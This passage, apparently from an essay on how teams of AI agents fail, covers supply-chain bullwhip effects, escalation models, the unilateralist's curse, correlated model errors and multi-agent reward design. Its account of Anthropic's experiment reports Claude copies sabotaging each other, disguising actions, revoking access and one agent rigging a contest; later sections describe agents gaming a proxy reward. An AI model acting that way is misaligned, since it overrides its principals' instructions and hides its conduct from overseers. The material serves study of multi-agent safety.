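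The result also limits how much sharing demand data can help. Part of the variance in an agent's orders comes from customer demand, and part comes from the agent's own decisions, which vary even when demand is fixed. Knowing what customers bought can reduce the first part, but it does not make the agent's ordering rule steadier. When Long and colleagues gave all the agents the current week's customer demand, total costs fell by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. Sharing data on stock and deliveries in transit helped little and often made the swings worse.

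Sharing inventory data reduced amplification in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which drew customer demand at random from 0 to 8 cases. When agents could see one another's stock and backlogs, the average variance of their orders fell from 39 to 20 with DeepSeek-V3 and from 31 to 14 with GPT-5. Orders still varied more than demand, which has a variance of only 6.7 when drawn this way. Nobody has yet explained why inventory data helped in this study and hurt in the other, which used different models, prompts and demand patterns.

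Jiang and colleagues told each agent to minimise its own cost, so their experiment is weaker evidence about teams that share a goal, but one result is still relevant to people who design such teams. When the agents shared no data, putting a stronger reasoning model in one of the upstream roles lowered that agent's cost but raised the whole chain's cost above that of a chain with four weaker models. Like Sterman's players, the agents gave too little weight to orders in transit. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the stronger model merely responded more effectively to misleading local information.

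Training can steady the agents. Long and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen-3 4B on the experience of all four roles and put copies of it in each role. The average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, and no agent ordered as many as 100 cases in any week. Training a separate model for each role, on that role's costs alone, left the team worse off than no training did. Long and colleagues credit the difference to feedback about the whole system. But the reward behind their main results was each agent's own cost from that week onwards, which had worked better as a reward than total cost. The successful training differed by pooling experience from every role in a single model, so the comparison doesn't show that a shared reward steadied the team.

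### When each reaction provokes another

Orders in the beer game travel up the chain, and a wholesaler cannot provoke the customers into buying more. Two agents that work on the same files can provoke each other. The English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson wrote down the simplest equations for such a pair between the world wars. He had arms races in mind, but the equations fit teammates too:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

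dy/dt = lx − by + h

Let x and y be the number of steps per hour that each of two agents takes to protect its work from the other, such as restoring a file the other has changed. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each agent reacts to the other, and a and b measure how quickly each agent's activity dies down by itself. Richardson called the constants g and h grievances because they raise activity regardless of what the other side does. Between teammates, a grievance could be an instruction whose results the other agent's work keeps undoing.

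If y rises by one step an hour and stays at that new level, x eventually rises by k/a. That rise in x raises y by a further (k/a)·(l/b). The gain around the loop is therefore kl/(ab), and x and y grow without limit when kl exceeds ab.

The first case is stable, with a = b = 1, g = h = 2 and k = l = 0.5, so kl is 0.25 and ab is 1. Each agent settles at four steps an hour, because 0.5 × 4 − 4 + 2 = 0. An agent working alone would settle at two, the independent baseline. Mutual reaction therefore doubles the activity but does not keep increasing it.

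If k and l rise to 1.5 and nothing else changes, kl is 2.25. If both agents start from zero, each takes about 7 steps an hour after two hours, 26 after four and 214 after eight. Real agents would eventually hit some limit, such as the speed of the server.

Stability depends only on the product of k and l, so one calm agent can hold back an excitable one. With k = 3 and l = 0.2, the product is 0.6, and the pair settles at 20 and 6 steps an hour. Two copies of the excitable agent would have a product of 9 and keep escalating. Agents built on the same model are likely to react about equally strongly, so a team of copies may have no calm member.

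### Wikipedia's bots

Volunteers have written many small programs, called bots, that fix links and spelling and undo vandalism on Wikipedia. The bots share the goal of improving the encyclopedia, but nobody coordinates them. In *Even Good Bots Fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) counted how often one bot reverted another, restoring the page to how it was before the other bot's edit. They covered 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. On the English edition, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the ten years, while the average human editor reverted other humans 3 times. The figure for bots was 24 on the German edition and 185 on the Portuguese one.

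Bots make far more edits than people do, so these totals don't show that any single bot edit was more likely to start an exchange of reverts. The exchanges were also slow, with about a month between a typical revert and the response. Many involved bots that maintained links between language editions. If two such bots follow incompatible rules, each revert triggers one revert in response, a gain of 1, so the exchange can continue for years without growing.

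Researchers dispute whether the bots were fighting at all. In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) examined what the bots were doing in these reverts and concluded that the great majority were routine maintenance. When editors rename a page, for example, a bot updates the links to it. If they later change the name back, another bot restores the links, and this counts as a revert although both bots did their jobs. Geiger and Halfaker found only a few real conflicts. Their criticism is convincing because a revert shows only that a page returned to an earlier state. Anyone who searches the logs of AI agents for signs of escalation will face the same problem and will need to know why an agent undid something as well as how often.

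### Three agents with incompatible orders

There is no such doubt about the conflicts in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Anthropic gave three copies of a Claude model four hours to rewrite the server side of the same application in a new programming language, with a different language for each copy. None of the copies knew at the start that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each of several models, and says that a behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the test.

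All the models soon treated the others' changes as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage one another's work while protecting their own. The agents shut down one another's programs, disguised what they were doing and revoked one another's access to the machine. The sabotage grew more aggressive as the episodes went on, and its scope expanded beyond the assigned task, which was only to rewrite a program.

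Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds. In a settlement by force, one agent locked the others out. In a settlement by passivity, all but one gave up. In a truce, all three agreed on a way to end the conflict. The remaining episodes reached no settlement within the four hours. Most episodes with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement, while 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

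That 98% measures only how the conflicts ended and leaves out any damage the agents did beforehand. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent won by force and only later reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. Anthropic notes that the more capable models can also take forceful action faster. A user who checked the machine after half an hour might have found a Mythos 5 team in worse shape than the final figure suggests.

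Misread intent can drive such a loop from the start. An agent overwrites a file as ordered. A second agent, which doesn't know about the orders, mistakes the change for an attack and retaliates. The first agent is then right to suspect sabotage, and each further step gives both agents better evidence of hostility. In Richardson's equations, misreading has the same effect as increasing k and l. If both agents in the stable example treat each of the other's steps as three times as hostile as it is, their coefficients rise from 0.5 to 1.5, the values in the runaway case.

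The same reasoning explains how a truce can work. In many of the episodes that ended well, the agents recognised that the others were following conflicting orders. They left written apologies, removed their sabotage and asked for a human to step in. The orders still conflicted, but the agents no longer had a reason to retaliate. These truces also depended on having somewhere to leave a message. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents with no other way to coordinate flooded a shared job queue with requests.

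The three agents did not strictly share a goal. They served one principal, meaning the party whose instructions an agent follows, because the same experimenters gave them all their orders for the same program. But at most one of the three orders could succeed, so Hammond and colleagues would call this conflict rather than miscoordination. Anthropic does not say whether the agents could have known that their orders came from one source. The result matters for teams because an orchestrator, or a company with several departments, can accidentally assign incompatible tasks that are meant to serve the same goal.

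Even a peaceful settlement can depart from what the principal asked for. In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest in which the best-performing language would win. In one, the agent assigned Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. Rust won, and the other two agents abandoned their instructions and handed over the program.

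## Why more agents can mean more extreme outcomes

The three Claude agents sabotaged one another because each noticed and misread what the others were doing. A large group can also produce extreme results when no agent reacts to any other. If the agents' mistakes are independent, at least one agent will probably do something rash. Shared mistakes make a rash act less likely, but much of the group may commit it at once.

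### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose the hospital expands its fleet to 300 robots, and each passes a fire exit that looks like a shortcut. Opening the exit sets off an alarm that stops all deliveries for an hour, which lowers the fleet's own score. Each robot judges for itself whether opening the exit would help the fleet, and has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding that it would.

One robot leaves the exit shut with probability 0.99. If the robots' errors are independent, two of them both leave it shut with probability 0.99 × 0.99, and all 300 do so with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. In general, if each of n agents errs with probability p, the chance that at least one of them acts is

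P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 300 robots each make one decision, and each independently has a 1% chance of erring, the chance that at least one errs is about 95%. For 69 robots, it is about 50%. To reduce the risk for 300 robots to 1%, each robot would have to err only about once in 30,000 decisions.

The unilateralist's curse, described in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), arises when agents want the same good outcome, each judges with some error whether an act serves it, and any of them can act without the others' consent. It can arise even if no agent is selfish or biased towards action. In the paper's model, an act has a true value, which is negative if the act does harm. Each agent estimates that value with a random error and acts if its estimate is above zero. The act therefore happens whenever the most optimistic agent's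 estimate is above zero, and the more agents there are, the further that estimate tends to be above the true value.

If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and V is −1, a lone agent acts wrongly 16% of the time, and at least one agent in a group of four does so about half the time. The robots' 1% error rate corresponds to a V of about −2.3, so a typical robot would judge the fire exit a clearly bad idea. But the highest of 300 estimates is on average about 2.9 too high, which is enough to make the fire exit look like a good idea.

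One of the paper's historical cases is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, but it took only one person's decision for rabbits to destroy large areas of farmland. The curse also applies when any one agent can block a plan. If each of 300 agents independently has a 1% chance of wrongly objecting to a good plan, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them will stop it.

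Tests on one agent are unlikely to reveal the problem. An engineer who led a single robot past the exit 50 times would have a 61% chance of never seeing it open the door. Comparing the fleet with its independent baseline wouldn't help either, because the curse occurs without contact between robots and is therefore already part of that baseline. Other robots may also follow the first one through the exit, as they did in the jam described earlier. A large fleet can therefore make a first rash act more likely, and feedback can then lead other robots to repeat it.

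### Deferring to the group

To correct this, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity: an agent that could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias. The agents can share their data and reasoning before acting, although that takes time and they may still disagree. Each agent can instead adjust its own estimate. A third option, described in the paper as "comply in action, defy in thought", is for agents to keep their opinions but leave the decision to a vote or to one chosen member.

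In the model, with five agents and a V of −1, the chance of a harmful act is 58% if any agent can go ahead alone, 16% if one agent chosen in advance decides, and 3% if the majority decides.

It is hard for an agent to adjust its own estimate correctly. Its choice matters only if nobody else acts, in which case the others presumably think the act is bad. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example with three agents whose impressions are each right 75% of the time. If an agent with a favourable impression assumes the other two have unfavourable ones, it should put the chance that the act is good at only 25%, and hold back. But if every agent reasons this way, nobody acts, whatever their impressions. The others' inaction is then no evidence that the act is bad, so the agent should trust its own impression after all.

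The solution is for agents to act at random with a carefully chosen probability. In the post's example of 15 agents who should act if the odds are better than even, each agent with a favourable impression goes ahead about 15% of the time. By the same formulas, if the act is harmful, the chance that somebody commits it falls to 43%, from 99% when each agent simply follows its own impression. However, there is also an 18% chance that nobody carries out a good act. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time, so agents that can communicate do far better than agents that can only reason about what the others will do.

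Critics of the principle point to history, and Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. They reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that the curse could be real and still have done good overall in societies that were too obedient. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding better ideas still hold dissenters back, so a general rule of conformity would only slow progress further.

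Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions often correct for the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule can pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later testing exists to catch them. Armstrong worries more about cases without such safeguards: rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He puts future AI in all three groups.

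These objections depend on how much restraint already exists. Ellsberg risked prison, but a software agent that oversteps its task faces no comparable penalty unless its designers create one, so the record of human dissent is weak evidence for letting agents act alone. Agents can also report a disagreement to a person without acting on it. A commenter on the essay defending unilateral action similarly suggests thinking unilaterally but acting multilaterally.

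A vote among the agents has a more serious weakness. If 300 robots are rewarded only for delivering parcels, they will vote for whatever delivers more parcels, and the nurses will have no say. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge this kind of difficulty and discuss giving a vote to everyone the act would affect. Voting also relies on the voters making different mistakes.

### Shared errors and the limits of averaging

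To see how much shared mistakes matter, suppose each agent's error has variance s² and any two agents' errors have correlation r. The errors are unrelated when r is 0 and identical when r is 1. If part of each error has a common cause, such as a faulty map that all the robots read, r is between 0 and 1 and equals the share of the variance due to that cause.

The variance of a sum contains one term of s² for each agent and one term of rs² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of agents. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error:

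Var(average) = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

Adding agents shrinks (1 − r)/n towards zero, but it leaves r untouched. With 300 agents and r = 0.3, the variance is 0.302s², so the typical error is 0.55s. Ten agents would have managed 0.61s, and the other 290 hardly help. If the errors were independent, the typical error of 300 agents would be only 0.058s. Another way to express the loss is the effective number of agents:

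effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For this group it is 3.3. It can never exceed 1/r, however many agents join.

Shared errors do more harm when agents' actions add up, as they do on a shared server, than when a group averages its judgements. The typical error of the total grows with the square root of the number of agents if their errors are independent, but in proportion to the number of agents if one controller makes the same error for all of them. Suppose 300 agents each decide how many requests a minute to send, each is typically off by 10, and the server has room for 1,000 more requests a minute than planned. Independent errors would typically put the total off by about 170 requests a minute, which the server could handle, but if every agent sent 10 too many, the extra 3,000 would overload it.

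| | Typical error in the total | Chance of overloading the server |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 173 | less than 1 in 100 million |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 1,650 | 27% |
| One controller | 3,000 | 37% |

A company that doubles its fleet of agents will probably double its server capacity too. Independent errors then become smaller relative to the spare capacity, but an error by the controller is as dangerous as before.

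Correlation has the opposite effect in the fire exit example. If all 300 robots make the same judgement, the chance that any of them opens the door drops from 95% to 1%, but in that 1% of cases all 300 try to open it. The table assumes that errors follow a bell curve and that each robot still errs 1% of the time.

| Correlation between robots' errors | At least one opens the exit | More than 30 try to open it | Average number that try |
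|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | effectively never | 3 |
| 0.3 | 55% | about 1% | 3 |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 3 |

With a moderate correlation, the fleet is still more likely than not to produce a lone offender, and it can also produce many offenders at once. An engineer who monitored only the average number of offenders would see no difference between the three fleets.

### Copies that choose alike

Alongside the sabotage experiment, Anthropic reports several cases in which copies of a Claude model made the same choice without needing to. In an early version of an experiment where agents built a game together, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop", though they could have chosen almost any name. In another experiment, Anthropic asked each agent in a group to make something impressive on its own. Over half built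 either a compiler or a ray tracer, a program that renders images by following rays of light. The agents could have discussed their plans, but those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

Duplicate branch names do little harm, but the same tendency did more damage in the job-queue experiment mentioned earlier, where the agents shared a system with limited bandwidth. They wrote background programs that requested a place in the queue 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

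Agents can escalate because of their incentives as well as their shared habits. If the other agents ask once a second, an agent that asks 30 times a second will probably get more of its jobs through. If they all ask that often, none has an advantage and the queue is overloaded. Willis and colleagues describe the same dilemma for AI assistants that share a service with a cap on requests. They also mention that programs collecting training data have knocked small code-hosting sites offline. The agents in these examples serve different users, but teammates can face the same dilemma if each one's instructions mention only its own jobs.

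Anthropic's examples come from experiments in which copies of a model started from almost the same position. It expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and some will run on other companies' models. But an orchestrator that gives 30 subagents nearly identical prompts creates much the same conditions as those experiments.

### Synchronised retries

Software without any AI can fail in the same way. Suppose 300 programs use a server that can answer 100 requests a second. Each program sends a request every ten seconds and gives up if it gets no answer within one second. The programs normally send their requests at scattered times, so the server gets about 30 a second, well below its limit.

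Then the network fails for a moment and all 300 programs lose their connections. Each follows the same rule and retries exactly ten seconds later, so all the requests arrive together. The server splits its capacity among them and would need three seconds to finish, but every program times out after one second. Ten seconds later they all retry and time out again.

The server can stay unusable indefinitely, even though the original fault is gone and the average load is less than a third of its capacity. Each failed request leads to exactly one new request, a gain of 1, as with the Wikipedia bots that kept reverting each other. The fault synchronised the programs, so they did not have to start in step. The server could handle the same 300 requests if they were spread over ten seconds, so engineers often add a random delay to each retry.

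AI agents that share a tool are vulnerable to this failure whenever an outage interrupts them all at once. Agents that respond to an error by trying harder, as those in Anthropic's queue did, increase the load when the system is least able to handle it.

### How much different models' errors overlap

Using different models should reduce r, but several studies have found that models are less independent than their different names suggest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture chose the same wrong answer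 more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Comparing models' shared errors with random choice overstates their overlap, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others to any model. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by checking how often other models gave the same wrong answer. A modest overlap remained after the correction, with pairs drawn from 38 models scoring around 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

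The effect on voting can still be severe. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.39, so by the formula above the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

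People also disagree on some of these questions, so the correct answers are debatable. But where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 judges. By Kohli's estimate, panels of ten people were worth four to six. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

Newer and more capable models don't appear to be more independent of one another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested models on picking the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three rival companies, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Five small models that anyone can download, each tested with two prompts to make ten judges, made many more errors. Those errors had a correlation of only 0.21, so the ten judges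 were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

Nobody has established why accurate models share so many of their remaining errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found some of the same confident mistakes in GPT-4.1 and Claude models in a small exploratory sample. It suggests that the causes could be shared biases from training data, common misconceptions or faulty questions. If the answer key is wrong, good models that answer correctly are all marked wrong, so part of the 0.56 may come from the test. All these studies measure answers to set questions, and the correlation could be higher or lower between agents deciding whether to bypass a blocked login.

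### When diversity helps

A group of models can fail to choose the right answer even when one of its members gives it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models. A majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, because the models that failed usually chose the same wrong answer. But identifying the best model requires questions with known answers, which a team may not have for a new kind of task.

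Adding a different model helps if its independence makes up for any loss of accuracy. Take the plain average of two estimates, one with typical error s and the other with typical error t, where the correlation between the errors is c. The variance of the average is (s² + t² + 2cst)/4, so the average beats the first estimate alone if

t² + 2cst < 3s²

If the errors of two estimates have a correlation of 0.56, averaging the estimates still helps when the second's typical error is up to 26% larger than the first's. The limit rises to 66% at a correlation of 0.07, which Hossain and colleagues found between the errors of leading models and those of small downloadable ones when both were used as judges.

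They also tested mixed panels. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 on a general test, and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of just the three leading models from different companies did better, at 93.3%. On a test about safety, where the leading models were barely more accurate than the small ones, the mixed panel was the most accurate at 71.3%, compared with 68.0% for those three. With only 300 to 400 comparisons per test, gaps of two or three points could be chance, but the pattern fits the formula, which predicts that variety helps most when no member is much better than the rest.

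Models can also differ in ways that don't affect their mistakes. Tieman and Markou measured the overlap in patterns between two models' texts by checking how much better the texts compressed together than separately, after adjusting for the mix of characters. Pairs with the least overlap had about half as many excess shared failures as pairs with the most (0.086 versus 0.167). Differences in the texts' meaning showed no such relationship on their own. The study found only an association, and it tested plain question answering without tools or memory.

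Varying the instructions given to copies of one model may help a little. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that agents with different personas produced less similar outputs and succeeded more often than agents that shared a persona. In every arrangement tested, however, the agents' outputs became more alike as the group grew.

All these gains depend on the agents pooling their judgements before any of them acts. When any agent can act alone, variety among them makes it more likely that one will act rashly, as it does at the fire exit.

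## What teams learn when trained on one shared reward

Training would probably stop the robots from opening the fire exit, because the alarm halts deliveries and lowers the fleet's score. But training strengthens any behavior that raises the score, whether or not the designers want it. Each robot also has little to learn from, because its only feedback is a score for the whole fleet.

### How one number changes many policies

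Training repeats a short cycle. Every agent picks an action at random, using the probabilities in its current policy. The choices form a joint action, and the environment returns one team reward R. The learning program subtracts b, the average reward of recent rounds, and uses the difference to adjust every agent. In a simple version, each agent keeps a numerical preference for each action, and the preference for the action it took changes by

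α(R − b)(1 − p)

Here p is the probability the agent had given that action, and α sets the speed of learning. Preferences for the other actions move the opposite way. Suppose a robot chooses between two corridors with equal probability, α is 0.02, and the fleet delivers 60 parcels in a round when the average is 50. The robot's preference for the corridor it took rises by 0.1, and its preference for the other falls by 0.1. Under the standard softmax conversion from preferences to probabilities, it now has a 55% chance of taking the same corridor again.

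All the other robots also become more likely to repeat what they did, including one that spent the round stuck against a wall. Over many rounds such accidents cancel out, because a stuck robot makes a good score slightly less likely. In a large team this takes a long time. Suppose a robot's better action delivers one more parcel than its worse one, and chance typically moves each robot's deliveries up or down by one. The total for 100 robots then typically varies by 10. To tell a difference of one parcel from that noise, a robot has to try each action about 800 times, compared with 8 times if it could learn from its own deliveries alone. (Both figures require the difference to be twice its standard error.)

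### Separating one agent's contribution

Counting each robot's own deliveries would remove the noise, but it would also reward robots that get in the others' way. A difference reward avoids this by comparing the team's reward with what the team would have earned without agent i:

Dᵢ = R(a) − R(a without i)

Suppose robots A, B and C deliver 4, 3 and 3 parcels, for a total of 10. C parks in the corridor between trips, and without C, A and B would have delivered a total of 12.

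| Robot | Own deliveries | Team reward | Team reward without it | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 10 | 12 | −2 |

Only the difference reward discourages C. It also aligns each robot's reward with the team's score. R(a without i) doesn't depend on what robot i does, so any change in the robot's action that raises Dᵢ raises R by the same amount.

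The round without C never took place, so engineers need a simulator or a learned model to estimate its result. Difference rewards can also be uninformative. If two robots hold the same door open, removing either one leaves it open, so both get zero even though one of them was needed.

### Value decomposition and central critics

Value decomposition learns how to split the team's reward. Value decomposition networks (VDN) estimate a value Qᵢ for each agent's possible actions and add the estimates up:

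Q_total = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ

If a team's value is estimated as the sum of one value per agent, each agent can pick the action with its own highest value, and together these choices give the highest total. Ten agents with five actions each then compare 50 values in all, rather than 9,765,625 joint actions. But the sum is accurate only if each agent's contribution doesn't depend on what the others do.

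QMIX, a later method, combines the values with a learned function that can take many shapes but must never fall when one of the Qᵢ rises. The ranking of an agent's actions therefore cannot depend on what its teammates do at the same time. The hospital's short corridor violates this assumption, because it is the best choice for a robot only if fewer than 40 others take it.

*CURO* (2022) reports a test in which eight predators hunted eight prey on a grid. The team earned 10 points for each catch and lost 2 whenever a predator tried to catch prey alone. QMIX did not learn any policy that earned a positive reward, and *CURO* attributes this to the restriction on QMIX's value function. QPLEX, which has no such restriction, also failed, so removing the restriction is not enough to solve the problem.

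Other methods use a central critic, which receives the full state during training. In COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), the critic estimates the value of the joint action the team took and of each joint action that would have resulted if only agent i had chosen differently. Agent i learns from the gap between the first estimate and the average over all its possible actions, weighted by how likely it was to take each. This is close to a difference reward, but it needs good estimates for joint actions the team has rarely tried.

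MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) usually does not divide credit for the team's reward among the agents. Its critic predicts that reward from the state, and every agent learns from the difference between the prediction and the result. Subtracting the prediction removes noise caused by easy or hard situations, but not noise caused by teammates. Even so, *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which agents trained on the team reward alone did as well as agents trained with methods designed for credit assignment.

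None of these methods changes what the reward measures. If a robot speeds up deliveries by blocking a fire exit, its difference reward is positive, and better credit assignment teaches it to block the exit more reliably.

### The climbing game

A team can settle on a poor joint action even when the reward measures exactly what the designers want. The best-known example is the climbing game, from *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* by Claus and Boutilier (1998). Two agents each pick one of three actions, and both receive the reward shown in the table.

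| | A plays 1 | A plays 2 | A plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B plays 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| B plays 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| B plays 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The agents earn the most, 11, when both play action 1. At the start, however, each agent's partner acts more or less at random. Against a random partner, A earns an average of −6.3 from action 1, −7.7 from action 2 and 3.7 from action 3. B averages −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7 from the same actions. Both therefore drift to action 3 and earn 5.

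While A keeps playing action 3, B discovers that action 2 pays 6 and switches to it. A then discovers that action 2 pays 7 and switches too. Neither can now gain by changing alone, so they stay at 7. If B mixed actions 1 and 2, action 1 would become A's best reply only once B played it more than 77% of the time.

The agents are unlikely to reach the better outcome by chance. Suppose each agent explores 5% of the time and then picks any of the three actions at random. Both play action 1 once in 3,600 rounds on average. In those rounds, one plays 1 while the other plays 2 about 116 times, with a penalty of 30 each time. *MESA* (2024) analyses larger versions of the game and finds that popular exploration strategies search them inefficiently.

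The agents fail even when information about the best joint action is available. Claus and Boutilier also tested learners that recorded a value for every joint action, and these did little better. They could know that a reward of 11 was available, but each still judged its own actions by what its partner usually did. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that agents with a central critic and agents with separate critics both settled on action 3, which pays only 5. The central critic had the information about the best joint action, but the agents' separate policies could not use it.

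Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation. An agent underrates an action because it earns a low reward with most of the partner's choices. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested a version of this problem with larger teams. A network that learned one value per joint action could not learn the rewards in the time allowed because there were too many joint actions. Networks that split the value among agents at least ranked the second-best actions correctly.

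One remedy is optimism, or judging each action by the best reward it has ever produced. That solves the original game, since action 1 has once produced a reward of 11. But *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a variant in which the reward when both agents play action 2 is either 14 or 0, with equal chances. Optimistic learners favor action 2 because they judge it by the 14, although the average reward is only 7, a mistake similar to the one behind the unilateralist's curse.

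A team that earns 7 instead of 11 is underperforming, not escalating. Escalation becomes likely when the reward is only a proxy for what the designers want and the team finds a way to earn far more reward than they thought possible.

### Joint exploits of a proxy reward

Suppose a team has ten agents with five possible actions each, and its designers want to check a planned joint action for loopholes. Changing one agent's action at a time gives them 40 variations to test. Changing two at a time adds 720 more, and there are 9,765,625 possible joint actions in total. Testing only the one-agent and two-agent changes would miss any exploit that needs three agents to change their actions together. Training samples a great many of the possible combinations, though not all of them, and reinforces those that increase the shared reward.

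Suppose two delivery robots earn one point each time a scanner records a parcel changing hands. On a normal delivery, a robot collects a parcel from the depot and hands it to a nurse, which makes two scans. Each robot takes four minutes to make a round trip, so the pair delivers 30 parcels and earns 60 points an hour. But the robots can instead stand in the corridor and pass one parcel back and forth. If each pass takes five seconds, they earn 720 points an hour and deliver nothing.

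A lone robot cannot do this, because it has nobody to pass the parcel to, so tests of single robots would miss it.

The two robots also earn the most under the proxy score by passing all the time. If they spend a share x of their time passing and the rest delivering, they earn 60(1 − x) + 720x points an hour, which rises steadily with x. A bonus of 20 points per delivery would raise the score for delivering full-time to 660 points an hour, still less than the 720 for passing. A bonus of 23 would raise it to 750, and the best policy would switch to delivering all the time. A small error in the size of the bonus can therefore determine whether the hospital gets any parcels.

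Training can reach this exploit more easily than the best result of the climbing game. Two robots that meet in a queue and happen to exchange a parcel earn an extra scan, so even a clumsy first attempt is rewarded. Progress is slow at first. If each robot is willing to exchange a parcel 1% of the time, they succeed on one occasion in 10,000. At 10% they succeed on one in 100, and at 50% on one in four. The more often one robot cooperates, the more the other gains by cooperating, so there is positive feedback between their policies. Designers watching the score might see almost no change for a long time and then a sudden jump.

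Difference rewards would make matters worse. If either robot disappeared while the other kept trying to pass, the scans would stop, so each robot would get credit for all 720 points.

The robots might never have learned to pass parcels if a failed exchange had lost them 30 points, as in the climbing game. Relative overgeneralisation can therefore accidentally protect designers from some joint exploits. Methods that help agents find a difficult but valuable joint action would weaken that protection, because training reinforces loopholes as well as good plans if both raise the score.

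### Hide-and-seek

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment is a well-known case of teams surprising their designers. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders' team earned 1 point if all its members were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but were not directly rewarded for doing so.

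At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and lock the boxes in place. After another 75 million games, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb into the shelters. After 10 million more, the hiders learned to move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before the seekers could use them.

Baker and colleagues expected the sequence to end there. After 380 million games in all, however, the seekers learned to take a box to the locked ramps, climb on top of it and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let an agent push itself along without touching the ground, and any box it was holding moved with it. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built their shelter. Agents also exploited other inaccuracies in the simulated physics, and some hiders ran away from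 the arena, using boxes as shields.

When the seekers rode boxes, they went beyond the behaviour the designers had intended. This is weaker evidence that a shared reward causes joint exploits, because one seeker appears able to ride a box alone. The measurements of teamwork concern more ordinary behaviour, such as locking boxes. During the preparation phase, teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes than a single hider did, and teams of three locked 36% more.

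Competition seems to have driven the sequence. The hiders had little reason to lock the ramps until the seekers started using them. Baker and colleagues also trained agents without opponents, rewarding them for reaching unfamiliar situations. When these agents had the full range of observations, they moved much less and hardly shifted the boxes. The comparison does not isolate the effect of competition, because the reward changed too. Still, a team without an opponent would lack this constant pressure to abandon a strategy that already works.

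The team's reward was a poor measure of what the agents had learned. The game was zero-sum, and the hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams ran out of time. So Baker and colleagues had to track how far the agents moved the boxes and ramps and how many they locked.

### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

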